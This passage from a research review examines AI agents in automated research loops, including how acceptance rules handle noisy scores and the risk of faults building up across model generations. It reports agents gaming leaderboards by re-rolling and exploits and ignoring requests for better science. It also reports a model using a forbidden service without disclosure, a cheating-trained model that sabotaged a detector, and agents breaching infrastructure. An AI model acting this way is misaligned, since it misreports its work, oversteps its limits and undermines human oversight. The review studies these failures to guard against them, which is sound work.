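The researchers also used "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy about its work, so the original agent carried on undisturbed. Another model then rated how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. The submissions are stronger evidence than these ratings, because an agent can give a false answer and the question may hint at the right one.

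| Task | The score | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model invented combinations of concepts | rose steadily | mostly research, with some gaming |
| Train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it survives later training | reached its maximum almost at once | devised harder tests and improved on those |
| Write a blog post defending a given claim | noisy ratings from a language model | nearly all re-rolling |

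In the first run, the best score climbed in steps, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Check-ins then showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had dropped the public test to optimize directly for the leaderboard. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. None of this noticeably harmed the run as a whole, so gaming can last a long time in one agent without becoming widespread among the others.

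Gaming the score took over in the blog post task. The agents were supposed to gather evidence for the claim that Claude's opinions have spread through the AI safety community like a parasite. They soon worked out how the judging models scored posts and concluded that the scores were noisy. All of them then began resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher rating. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

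The researchers intervened to ask for better science, but the agents kept to the original instruction to maximize the score. A second attempt with a different Claude model, a different number of agents, more time and no intervention ended in much the same way. Arcadia acknowledges that fixing the conclusion in advance may have led the agents to think that honest work wasn't the point.

One agent in the second attempt restarted without its earlier conversation in its context. It stopped re-rolling and began to collect and analyse data from a research forum. After it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

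A leaderboard can make honest work a losing strategy when scores are noisy. Suppose one agent submits the same post 30 times and a rival submits another post of equal quality 10 times. Each of the 40 ratings is equally likely to be the highest, so the first agent has a 75 percent chance of holding first place. If the rival instead spends its time on a single post that is better by one standard deviation of the noise, that post beats the highest of the first agent's 30 ratings only about 17 percent of the time.

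Arcadia judged the hidden-behaviour run by far the most successful. The score had already reached its maximum, so the agents independently built stricter tests and used them to improve their methods. The same thing happened in a repeat with one fewer agent. The researchers think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue its score. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in many other ways, including how clear it was what good work would look like. A strict keep-or-revert rule would have stopped this run at once, because no later version could have beaten a perfect score.

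### Can one agent's gaming spread to others?

Agents in a fleet may also pick up gaming from each other. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models on programming problems with tests that could be bypassed, until the models often bypassed them. They then showed some of these models' passing programs to other agents as examples from a teammate. The examples solved different problems from the ones those agents were given, so an agent could copy the trick but not the answer. A program counted as gaming only if it used a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

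The rates varied widely with ten examples from one of the trained models. The last column covers only cases where the agent's first attempt failed and the agent could revise its program after seeing the errors.

| Agent shown the examples | Gamed at the first attempt | Gamed while revising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
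| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick on its first attempt, but did so in a quarter of the cases where its own program had failed. Research loops consist largely of failed attempts followed by revisions, so testing only first attempts could miss much of the gaming in them.

Hu and colleagues also passed programs down a chain, with each agent learning from the previous agent's passing programs. The trained model supplied only the first set. Whether the trick spreads or dies out depends on a simple ratio:

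```
R = k × a / u

k = number of example programs each agent sees
a = chance that an agent games when exactly one example does
u = chance that it passes the tests when no example games
```

If a small share x of the passing programs use the trick, the chance that an agent sees one among its k examples is about k × x. It then uses the trick itself with probability a, so about k × x × a of all attempts pass by gaming. Honest attempts pass at a rate of about u, so the trick's new share of passing programs is about k × x × a / u. This is R = k × a / u times the old share, so the trick spreads if R is above 1.

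If k is 5 and a is 0.1, then on easy problems, where u is 0.9, R is 0.56 and the trick dies out because honest programs outnumber it. On hard problems, where u is 0.3, R is 1.67 and the trick spreads. The experiments followed this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the trick over the full set of problems, but on hard problems it often survived after the trained model had left. In some chains of Gemini agents, the trick became more common and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive.

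Agents could also pick up the exploit from plans written in ordinary language, without any code. Every agent tested on plans from one of the trained models gamed some of the problems, while agents given plans from an untrained version gamed at most 1 percent. Agents might therefore pick up a gaming strategy from a research log even after someone has removed the exploit from the script.

These results show what can happen after an agent has learned to game. They don't show how often gaming would start or spread in an ordinary research fleet, because Hu and colleagues trained the first agents in an environment that rewarded it, and their tasks were short programming problems. A keep-or-revert loop has little of the dilution they found, because each edit starts from a single incumbent. If that incumbent contains an exploit, the agent has no clean version beside it to work from.

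### Code, context or leaderboard

Agents could keep gaming the score for several reasons. An exploit stays in the code, so later edits build on it. An agent's context holds its earlier reasoning, which may make it likely to continue as before. A leaderboard gives the agent a reason to game the score again whenever a rival overtakes it.

Exploits in the code seem able to persist even when the agent's context doesn't carry over. In Oak's tennis loop, agents kept extending an exploit even though each round began with a new agent whose only information about earlier rounds came from the code and the log.

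Re-rolling leaves nothing in the code to build on, so whether agents keep doing it probably depends more on context and competition. Arcadia's restarted agent fits that explanation, although it is a single case. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also started a fresh session for every method, with only a memory file of earlier attempts, and just 1.6 percent of their methods were re-rolls. They had a leaderboard, but they also had to describe each method in writing and get its code approved before training, so the fresh sessions may not explain the low rate.

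A fresh context isn't always an advantage, because an agent on a long run can also lose information that discouraged it from gaming the score. In one of Rank and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Around the seventh hour, it used the service to generate data without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the text the model could still see. Several training runs had also failed by then, so the lack of progress may have contributed.

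An experiment could separate these causes by copying runs at the point where an agent has added an exploit and begun to extend it. Each copy would continue under one combination of three conditions:

- the exploit stays in the code, or the researchers remove it and keep the real improvements;
- the agent keeps its conversation and log, or a new agent starts with neither;
- the agent sees its rank against rivals, or only its own scores.

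Running ten copies of the agent in each of those eight combinations would give 80 continuations. The researchers would record whether each copy kept gaming the score in its next 20 submissions. Each condition would split the copies into two groups of 40, enough to detect a fall in persistence from 50 to 20 percent in most cases. All the copies should start with the same instructions, including any rules the original agent had lost from its context.

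If the code is responsible, new agents should extend the exploit when they inherit it and rarely recreate it when they don't. If the context is responsible, agents that keep their conversation should put the exploit back after the researchers remove it, even when they can't see any rivals. If the leaderboard is responsible, new agents given code without the exploit should start gaming the score again when they can see that they have fallen behind, as Arcadia's restarted agent did. A similar experiment on re-rolling could leave out the first condition and use four combinations.

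## Do stricter acceptance rules repair the loop?

A keep-or-revert loop accepts any edit that scores above the best so far, which lets in re-rolled scores and useless edits. Researchers have proposed several stricter rules that demand more of a change before keeping it. Some of these clearly improve single decisions, but that doesn't guarantee a better program at the end of a run.

### Five stricter rules

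The simplest rule is a noise band, a minimum gain based on how much the score varies when the code doesn't change. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control*, Khan, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2026) had an agent redesign a neural network that sets transmission power in a mobile phone network. They ran identical code repeatedly to set the band at 0.0005, and the loop kept only changes that raised the score by more than that. Over 81 experiments, the score rose from 1.3687 to 1.4775. The last three milestones each added 0.0015 to 0.0019, three to four times the band.

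How strict a band is depends on the noise. If 0.0005 was one standard deviation of a single run, an edit that does nothing would clear the band 24 percent of the time against an incumbent with average luck, or 8 percent of the time if it was two standard deviations. Khan and colleagues didn't repeat the search without the band, so their study doesn't show how much the band helped.

McNemar's significance test compares the two versions item by item, ignoring items that both get right or both get wrong. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each remaining item is at least as likely to favour the incumbent. The loop keeps the candidate only if luck would produce such a one-sided result less than 5 percent of the time. A candidate that breaks no items must therefore fix at least five, since the probability is 3.1 percent for five fixes and 6.3 percent for four. With 16 selection items,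 passing requires a measured gain of at least 31 percentage points. *SAGE* (2026) combines a test of this kind with a limit on how much a change may break.

Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in two. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. With a single candidate and no ties, an edit with no real effect passes one time in four instead of one time in two.

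A Bayesian threshold takes into account how good proposals usually are. In its simplest form, the rule is

```
keep if  measured gain > -m × e² / s²

m = average true effect of a proposed change
s = standard deviation of the true effects
e = standard deviation of the measurement error
```

When most proposals are harmful, their average effect m is negative, and a rewrite needs a larger measured gain to be accepted. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on TREC with the 1.5B model, rewrites after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. Such a rewrite needs a measured gain of 18.6 points if the measurement error is 10 points, but only 0.7 if the error is 2 points. First rewrites raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average, so they could pass under the formula even with a small measured loss. Hu and Tang prevented this by also requiring a positive measured gain.

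The fifth rule, from *PACE* by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), treats each decision as a series of bets. The loop starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at every item where the candidate and the incumbent differ. Wealth grows by half if the candidate is right and shrinks by half if the incumbent is right. The loop keeps the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

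If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the loop checks, so the loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But the limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still keep up to five on average.

The fixed stake also makes PACE miss small improvements. One win and one loss leave 0.75 of the original wealth, so a candidate must win about 63 percent of the differing items for wealth to grow in the long run. A candidate that fixes three items for every two it breaks has less than a 50 percent chance of ever passing, even with unlimited data.

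### Three rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang tested three of these rules in their confirmatory study, with eight runs of each rule in each setting. The table shows real gains, in accuracy points on held-out data, when selection used 16 items. The last two rows count changes over all 32 runs.

| Setting | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
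| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | -0.6 | 0.0 | -2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | -4.3 |
| Changes kept | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| Of these, harmful | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The loop kept only three changes in total under McNemar's test, none of them harmful, but it gave up about 7 and 12 points of real gain on TREC. With 64 items, it still finished about 4 and 6 points behind greedy acceptance there. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, rejecting every rewrite did not hurt performance.

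Select-then-confirm accepted a smaller share of harmful changes than greedy acceptance did, but finished 1.6 points lower on average (standard error 1.2). The Bayesian threshold finished 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1). It did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of m and s came from a single earlier run. Neither average difference is statistically significant, but the results make a benefit of more than a point unlikely.

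### Why better decisions did not make better runs

The same rules did well when Hu and Tang replayed decisions one at a time, each with 16 fresh items. The average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision raised it by 0.06 points under McNemar's test and by 0.28 under the Bayesian threshold.

A rule that rejected every change would also have beaten greedy acceptance in that comparison, because it would have scored zero, but it would gain nothing over a whole run. The average includes many late rounds with nothing worth keeping, while a run's progress comes from a few good changes. On TREC, the first round produced 38 to 54 percent of the final gain in greedy runs with the Qwen2.5 models. Rejecting one good early change can therefore forfeit more than a strict rule saves by avoiding many small losses.

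The replay also drew new items for every decision. The full runs reused theirs, so lock-in may already have made later changes harder to accept in those runs. In runs where Hu and Tang measured every candidate, the share that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in rounds 11 to 20. Greedy acceptance therefore rejected nearly everything by then, so a stricter rule could make a difference mainly in the early rounds, when proposals were most likely to help.

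Hu and Tang's small test with a fresh selection set every round fits this explanation. The loop kept 33 changes instead of 16, and its real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3, although it also had fewer valid candidates.

The tests' 5 percent error rates don't hold in these loops either. Those rates apply only to one fixed candidate tested on fresh items, but these loops test the best of four candidates on items they have used before.

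### When a strict rule does help

ZayxShawn reports better results for PACE from loops in which one model rewrote the prompts used by small Qwen models. The loops used the same 40 items repeatedly to decide which rewrites to keep. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the loop could make one large improvement by deleting it. PACE kept only that deletion in every run. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of those changes failed to improve accuracy on 120 separate questions.

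With the 1.5B model, PACE and greedy acceptance each gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, a difference that ZayxShawn considers within the noise of five runs. In a second experiment, where there was no large improvement to find, greedy acceptance still kept 13 to 21 changes per run. Most of them were useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE kept almost no changes, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

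An ordinary paired test did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so the benefit came from testing for significance rather than from PACE's betting. The experiments also suited strict rules, because the available gain was either very large or close to zero. When ZayxShawn made the planted fault milder, so that removing it would add about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC improved in several moderate steps, which a test on 16 items usually can't confirm.

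Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions. For whole exploratory runs, they used a variant that adjusts its stake. With 64 items on TREC, the variant gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model, against 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and 5.9 points with the 7B model, against 15.4. They did not reliably find the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn reports under greedy acceptance.

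A milder rule may suit a loop that has already found most of the improvements it can. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) started a prompt-editing loop from a strong prompt and scored each decision on 300 fresh questions. It compared greedy acceptance with two margin rules, using ten runs for each. The margins were measured in standard errors of the difference between the two prompt versions.

| Required gain | Changes kept per run | Real gain | Runs in which accuracy fell by more than 2 points along the way |
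|---|---|---|---|
| any | 12.0 | 3.7 points | 7 of 10 |
| one standard error | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0 of 10 |
| two standard errors | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 of 10 |

A margin of one standard error prevented the setbacks at almost no cost in final accuracy. It didn't produce a better prompt, however.

Tests on individual items would not help autoresearch much, because its noise comes mostly from the training seed. They could show a significant difference even between two runs of the same script. To test the edit itself, the loop would have to compare pairs of training runs. PACE needs at least eight pairs, which take 80 minutes at five minutes a run, so it could keep at most about six changes in a night. A noise band is more practical, since it requires only an estimate of the noise before the search starts.

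### Losses that the average hides

All these rules use one overall score, which can rise while part of the system gets worse. Hamm and Zhang ran another prompt-editing loop on six kinds of task, mostly arithmetic. In one run, a single edit raised average accuracy from 39 to 61 percent while accuracy on simple geometry fell from 29 to 8 percent.

In 13 of the 30 runs that checked only the average, at least one version scored more than 20 points below the starting level on some kind of task. Later edits repaired every such loss before the run ended. These losses matter if people use each version as the loop produces it, but they matter less in an overnight search that delivers only its final version.

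A loop can prevent losses in individual categories by also rejecting any edit that lowers a category's score too far, but the result depends on which version the edit is compared with. If the loop compares each edit with the current version and tolerates a loss of 5 points, ten accepted edits can take 50 points from the same category. In simulations where improving one category often hurt another, 20 to 58 percent of runs still lost a category under this check, compared with under 1 percent when edits were checked against the starting version with the same tolerance. In the experiment with real prompts, the final gain was about 6 points smaller with the check against the starting version than with greedy acceptance.

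Hamm and Zhang also prove that a large enough margin guarantees real improvement at every step. In their simulations with 100 items per category, this margin was 19 points, and the loop accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. The guarantee is practical only with far more data.

### Better proposals and second chances

A loop can also keep fewer useless edits by trying fewer of them. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, examined public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that improves the code behind published machine learning papers. The share of changes that helped fell from 70 percent in the first two rounds to 43 percent from the sixth round on, and the average gain fell from 3.6 to 0.3 percent. Late in a run, most training time went to changes that the loop then reverted.

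In their method, also called Rehearse, the agent proposes five changes and a language model judge predicts which will work best before any of them runs. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and a vote counts only if the two answers agree. The loop then trains only the winner. To test the judge, Ji and Ding gave it 366 pairs of past changes with the results hidden. When it gave a verdict early in a run, it was right 82.8 percent of the time. Once the code contained three or more successful changes, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent, although the judge gave verdicts more often.

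Giving the judge a short memory restored late accuracy to 83.5 percent. For each proposal, this memory listed only the most similar past changes and whether each had worked. The full history helped less (70.8 percent), and adding the recorded reasons for failures made the short memory less useful.

Ji and Ding then ran Karpathy's loop with 30-minute experiments, five times for each method.

| How the loop chose each experiment | Improvement in val_bpb after 100 experiments |
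|---|---|
| propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| propose several and run the judge's choice | 8.4% |
| the same, with the short memory | 10.7% |

These are the loop's own scores, so they include some luck. But every version made the same number of training runs, so luck should have raised all four results by similar amounts. The comparison doesn't count the extra proposals and judgements. Much of Rehearse's early advantage came from finding a smaller batch size sooner, but it also beat the ordinary loop on image classification and forecasting, where no single change dominated.

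Khan and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, a good idea that fails on its first attempt. In an earlier search, their agent had tried 17 families of network design, with one experiment each and no tuning. They then limited the agent to six families and protected each new one from reversion for a fixed number of experiments. The agent abandoned any family that hadn't overtaken the incumbent by then. The best design came from the fourth family. A colleague who ran a similar search got a different design and a lower score, so early choices still seemed to matter.

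### Repairing the report instead

A loop's reported progress can become more accurate even if its decisions don't improve. Hu and Tang's check achieves this by scoring only the starting and current versions on unused items. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reported gain, in accuracy points.

| Source of the reported gain | 16 selection items | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
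| the loop's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the loop's own scores overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average, so even the small check was much more accurate. With 256 selection items, the loop's scores were more accurate than the small check, although they were still biased by 1.8 points. A useful check must therefore be large enough to be more accurate than the loop's own scores.

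For autoresearch, the equivalent is to retrain the original and final scripts with new seeds. Five runs of each would take 50 minutes. If single runs vary by 0.001 bits per byte, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.0006, which is small compared with the gain of 0.0282 reported for Karpathy's overnight session.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more elaborate method, SIREN, for searches that end with a shortlist of candidates. After the search, SIREN freezes the shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate set of items in half, using one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It then averages the results and calculates confidence intervals that allow for the uncertainty in choosing among the candidates.

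In tests of SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same items gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. But that comparison exaggerates the winner's curse, because the reference uses SIREN's own weights, which barely favour good candidates. A candidate that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5 percent more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average.

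A fairer comparison is with a method that picks a single winner on one half of the data, scores it on the other half, and repeats this over many splits. The usual reported score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that method's, and this gap is a better estimate of the optimism in these searches.

### Which faults each remedy reaches

| Remedy | Lucky gains | Exploits that also work on the confirming data | Real improvements |
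|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter acceptance rules | keeps fewer | keeps them | misses more small ones |
| Checking each category against the start | little effect | keeps them | misses some that harm a category |
| Comparing proposals before a run | may try fewer useless edits | may favour them | finds more |
| Protecting new designs for a while | no effect | keeps them | may find more |
| Checking the final gain on unused data | corrects the report | still counts them | no effect |

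Data used to confirm a gain can expose an exploit that fits particular items. For example, the corrections in Oak's tennis program should fail on matches the agents never saw. But training on the whole evaluation file raises the score on both halves of the file, and an extra minute of training should help on any text. Both edits would pass a significance test, and more data would make the result more convincing.

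Strict rules could even increase the share of exploits among the changes a loop keeps. With 16 items, McNemar's test rejects a real gain of 10 points but can accept a leak that adds 40. Requiring each change to beat the current score by a margin also makes an exploit harder to remove, because a clean rewrite has to beat the inflated score by that margin.

Removing exploits requires restrictions that apply regardless of the score, though each restriction blocks only the exploits its designers thought of. Khan and colleagues checked a digital fingerprint of the scoring file in every round and gave each model ten seconds to process the whole test. A model that took longer got an error instead of a score, so the agent couldn't gain by hiding a slow solver inside it.

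Acceptance rules can also fail to protect something the score doesn't reflect. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies agents with redundant safeguards, where removing one causes no failure because another still covers the same problem. If a safeguard has no effect on the score, a paired test will not accept its removal, since the two versions give the same answers. But if the safeguard slightly lowers the score, removing it raises the score, and a test with enough data will accept the change.

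## What changes when the model being trained is a successor

If autoresearch keeps a bad edit, the edit does little harm because nobody relies on the small model being trained. An AI company that lets agents edit the training of its next model takes a bigger risk, because people will use that model and it may run the company's next round of research.

Some researchers worry that faults could then build up from one model to the next. Their argument has four steps:

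1. Agents do much of the research that goes into a company's next model.
2. Their loops keep a change that improves the score but also does harm that the score doesn't measure.
3. The harm survives review and later training, so the next model has a new fault.
4. That model runs the next loop, and because of its fault it adds more harm or fails to catch it.

If only the first two steps hold, the company wastes computing time. If the third also holds, the company releases a flawed model. That model may do damage, but people can still retrain or withdraw it. If the fourth holds too, a catastrophe becomes more likely, because a capable model might then weaken the safeguards on its successors until people could no longer correct those models.

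### How much of the research agents do

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents at the company worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. That figure counts running time, so it overstates the agents' contribution if a researcher starts four agents and uses the work of only one.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimated them in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and EconoTimes reports the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

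| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The length of task that leading models can complete had also grown rapidly in METR's tests, doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues then added longer and more open-ended tasks to the test suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks where a program can check the answer. Models did worse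 on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

METR separately studied the effect on a company's progress by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If the effects simply add up, AI's extra contribution would be 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, which is about 38 percent of current progress.

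That number is very uncertain. Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate of the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from these data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that such extrapolations give a task length, at an 80 percent success rate, 33 times what OpenAI's internal data support and 41 times what Google's do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended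 AI research* adds that most evaluations use narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, whereas researchers often have to backtrack or try an unusual approach before they know whether an idea is good.

The argument about ratchets requires much less than full automation, which Naam is probably right to think is further away than the benchmark trends imply. A keep-or-revert loop consists of short edits and a score that a program can compute, which is the kind of work agents do best. An agent can write a flawed training task even if it can't plan a year of research.

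### From a gamed score to a flawed model

Most edits that game the evaluation would make a successor weaker than its developers believe, without making it dangerous. If an agent copies evaluation text into the training data, the developers overestimate how well the model predicts text, but the model hasn't learned to deceive anyone.

The risk is greater when agents write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programming tasks, and in 50 of them a program can pass by printing the expected answers. The successor discovers the trick and its reward rises, so the loop keeps the tasks. Training has then reinforced cheating in the successor, even if the agent wrote the flawed tasks by mistake.

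In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers gave the model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Claude's real training that they knew to be vulnerable to those tricks. At about the same time as it learned to cheat, the model began to reason about hiding its goals and to cooperate with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts.

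Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this particular setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the broader misbehaviour did not appear, probably because a model that breaks a rule learns something more general about how to behave than a model that uses a permitted shortcut.

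The experiment is good evidence that gaming can turn into a broader fault. It doesn't show how often that would happen in a research loop, because people supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks. The sabotage result also matters for the last step of the argument, since a model with this fault would be bad at inspecting its successor's training.

Loops can do milder damage without any cheating, as when the methods in Chen and colleagues' study made small models worse at following instructions.

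### Sonnet 5 and an early version of Opus 4.8

The same study includes the closest published case to a loop that trains its own successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce alignment failures in an early checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment-relevant examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and the checkpoint scores 158, so the experiment tests whether a model can train one slightly stronger than itself.

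Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. Chen and colleagues imposed this limit to keep each attempt fast and cheap, though it also left the agent less to tamper with. They scored each attempt with a Petri audit that covered all ten failures.

An attempt could have a high score and still fail. Chen and colleagues rejected it if

- any of the ten failures became significantly worse, because fixing one can aggravate another;
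- the model became more aware that it was being evaluated, since it might then behave well only during audits;
- the model refused more harmless requests.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one that passed these checks scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

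The efficiency figure makes the agent look better than it should, because production training has to cover far more than ten failures and the checkpoint already had some alignment training. The 65 percent may also be slightly too favorable. If 50 solutions were equally good and a single audit had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-scoring solution would look 6.7 points better than it was, nearly the whole gap between 65 and 72. The real solutions differed in quality, so the bias should be smaller, but only a new audit of the best-scoring solution would remove it.

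The larger uncertainty is what the audit can detect. In the smaller-model experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. If a Claude model did the same here, it was related to the model it examined and might share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would normally do before releasing a model.

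Still, the case gives some support to the view that these loops are manageable. A person spending a minute on each example could read all 2,400 in the winning data set in 40 hours, but would need 5,000 hours for the roughly 300,000 preference pairs behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Anthropic had also judged that the agent posed very low alignment risk, though higher than earlier Sonnet models, and that it fell below the company's capability threshold for automated research.

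The experiment did not test the last step of the argument, because the trained checkpoint did not run another loop. The released Opus 4.8 got its 72 percent from Anthropic's own production training.

### Errors that no benchmark can catch

Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly because they considered research on them safer to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may miss its errors. With an objective benchmark, the decision does not depend on fallible human judgment.

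Results from keep-or-revert loops are easier to check than those from other automated research, which is a good reason to worry less about the loops. Suppose one agent proposes a way to lower a measured deception rate, and another argues that a new training method will remain safe in much more capable models. Anyone can rerun the deception measurement with new seeds and questions. The safety argument may contain a mistake that no available experiment would reveal, and adding reviewers doesn't help much if they share the same wrong intuition.

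But somebody has to decide what the benchmark measures, because a loop that optimizes against ten known failures gets no feedback on an eleventh. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as their first concern about letting AI train AI, since these might have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Their second concern is speed. They could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only during days of agentic work. Alignment research might then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

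METR's finding about evaluation design makes this more pressing. If agents are good at raising scores but poor at designing new evaluations, people still have to write the tests while agents produce more and more changes to test. The objectivity of the loop then depends on the human judgment used in writing those tests, and Bowkis and colleagues' concern applies there too.

### What stands between a loop and a release

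So far, the alignment scores of successive models don't suggest that faults are accumulating. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a later model, did better on its automated behavioural audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. If detectable harm were passing from generation to generation, one would expect the scores to get worse. The comparison can't exclude harm the audit misses, and it doesn't separate the effect of agents' research from everything else that changed between the models.

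There also seems to be no published case of a gaming edit that passed through successive generations of models. The known cases ended within a single run or in a model that nobody used for further research. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because agents have done a large share of this work for only about a year, and companies don't publish most of what happens in their training.

People also still control what passes from the loop into a product. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

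An incident in the summer of 2026 tested these controls. Agents got past the technical barriers and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, but people noticed the breach. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Stopping one line of work doesn't stop the rest. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers who want to keep their processors busy will tend to switch to training loops that the rules still permit.

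It is also unclear how much human review catches. A reviewer who approves a higher-scoring change after reading only the agent's summary will catch less than one who reads the training data and repeats the experiment. Agents also produce changes faster than people can study them. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

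### Would a fault grow or fade?

A fault that passes to the next model need not keep growing. Suppose a company measures how often each generation of its models games the score when it does research:

```
next g = k × g + n

g = share of research attempts in which a model games the score
k = how strongly that gaming raises the rate in the next model, after all checks
n = gaming that each new model learns from the rest of its training
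```

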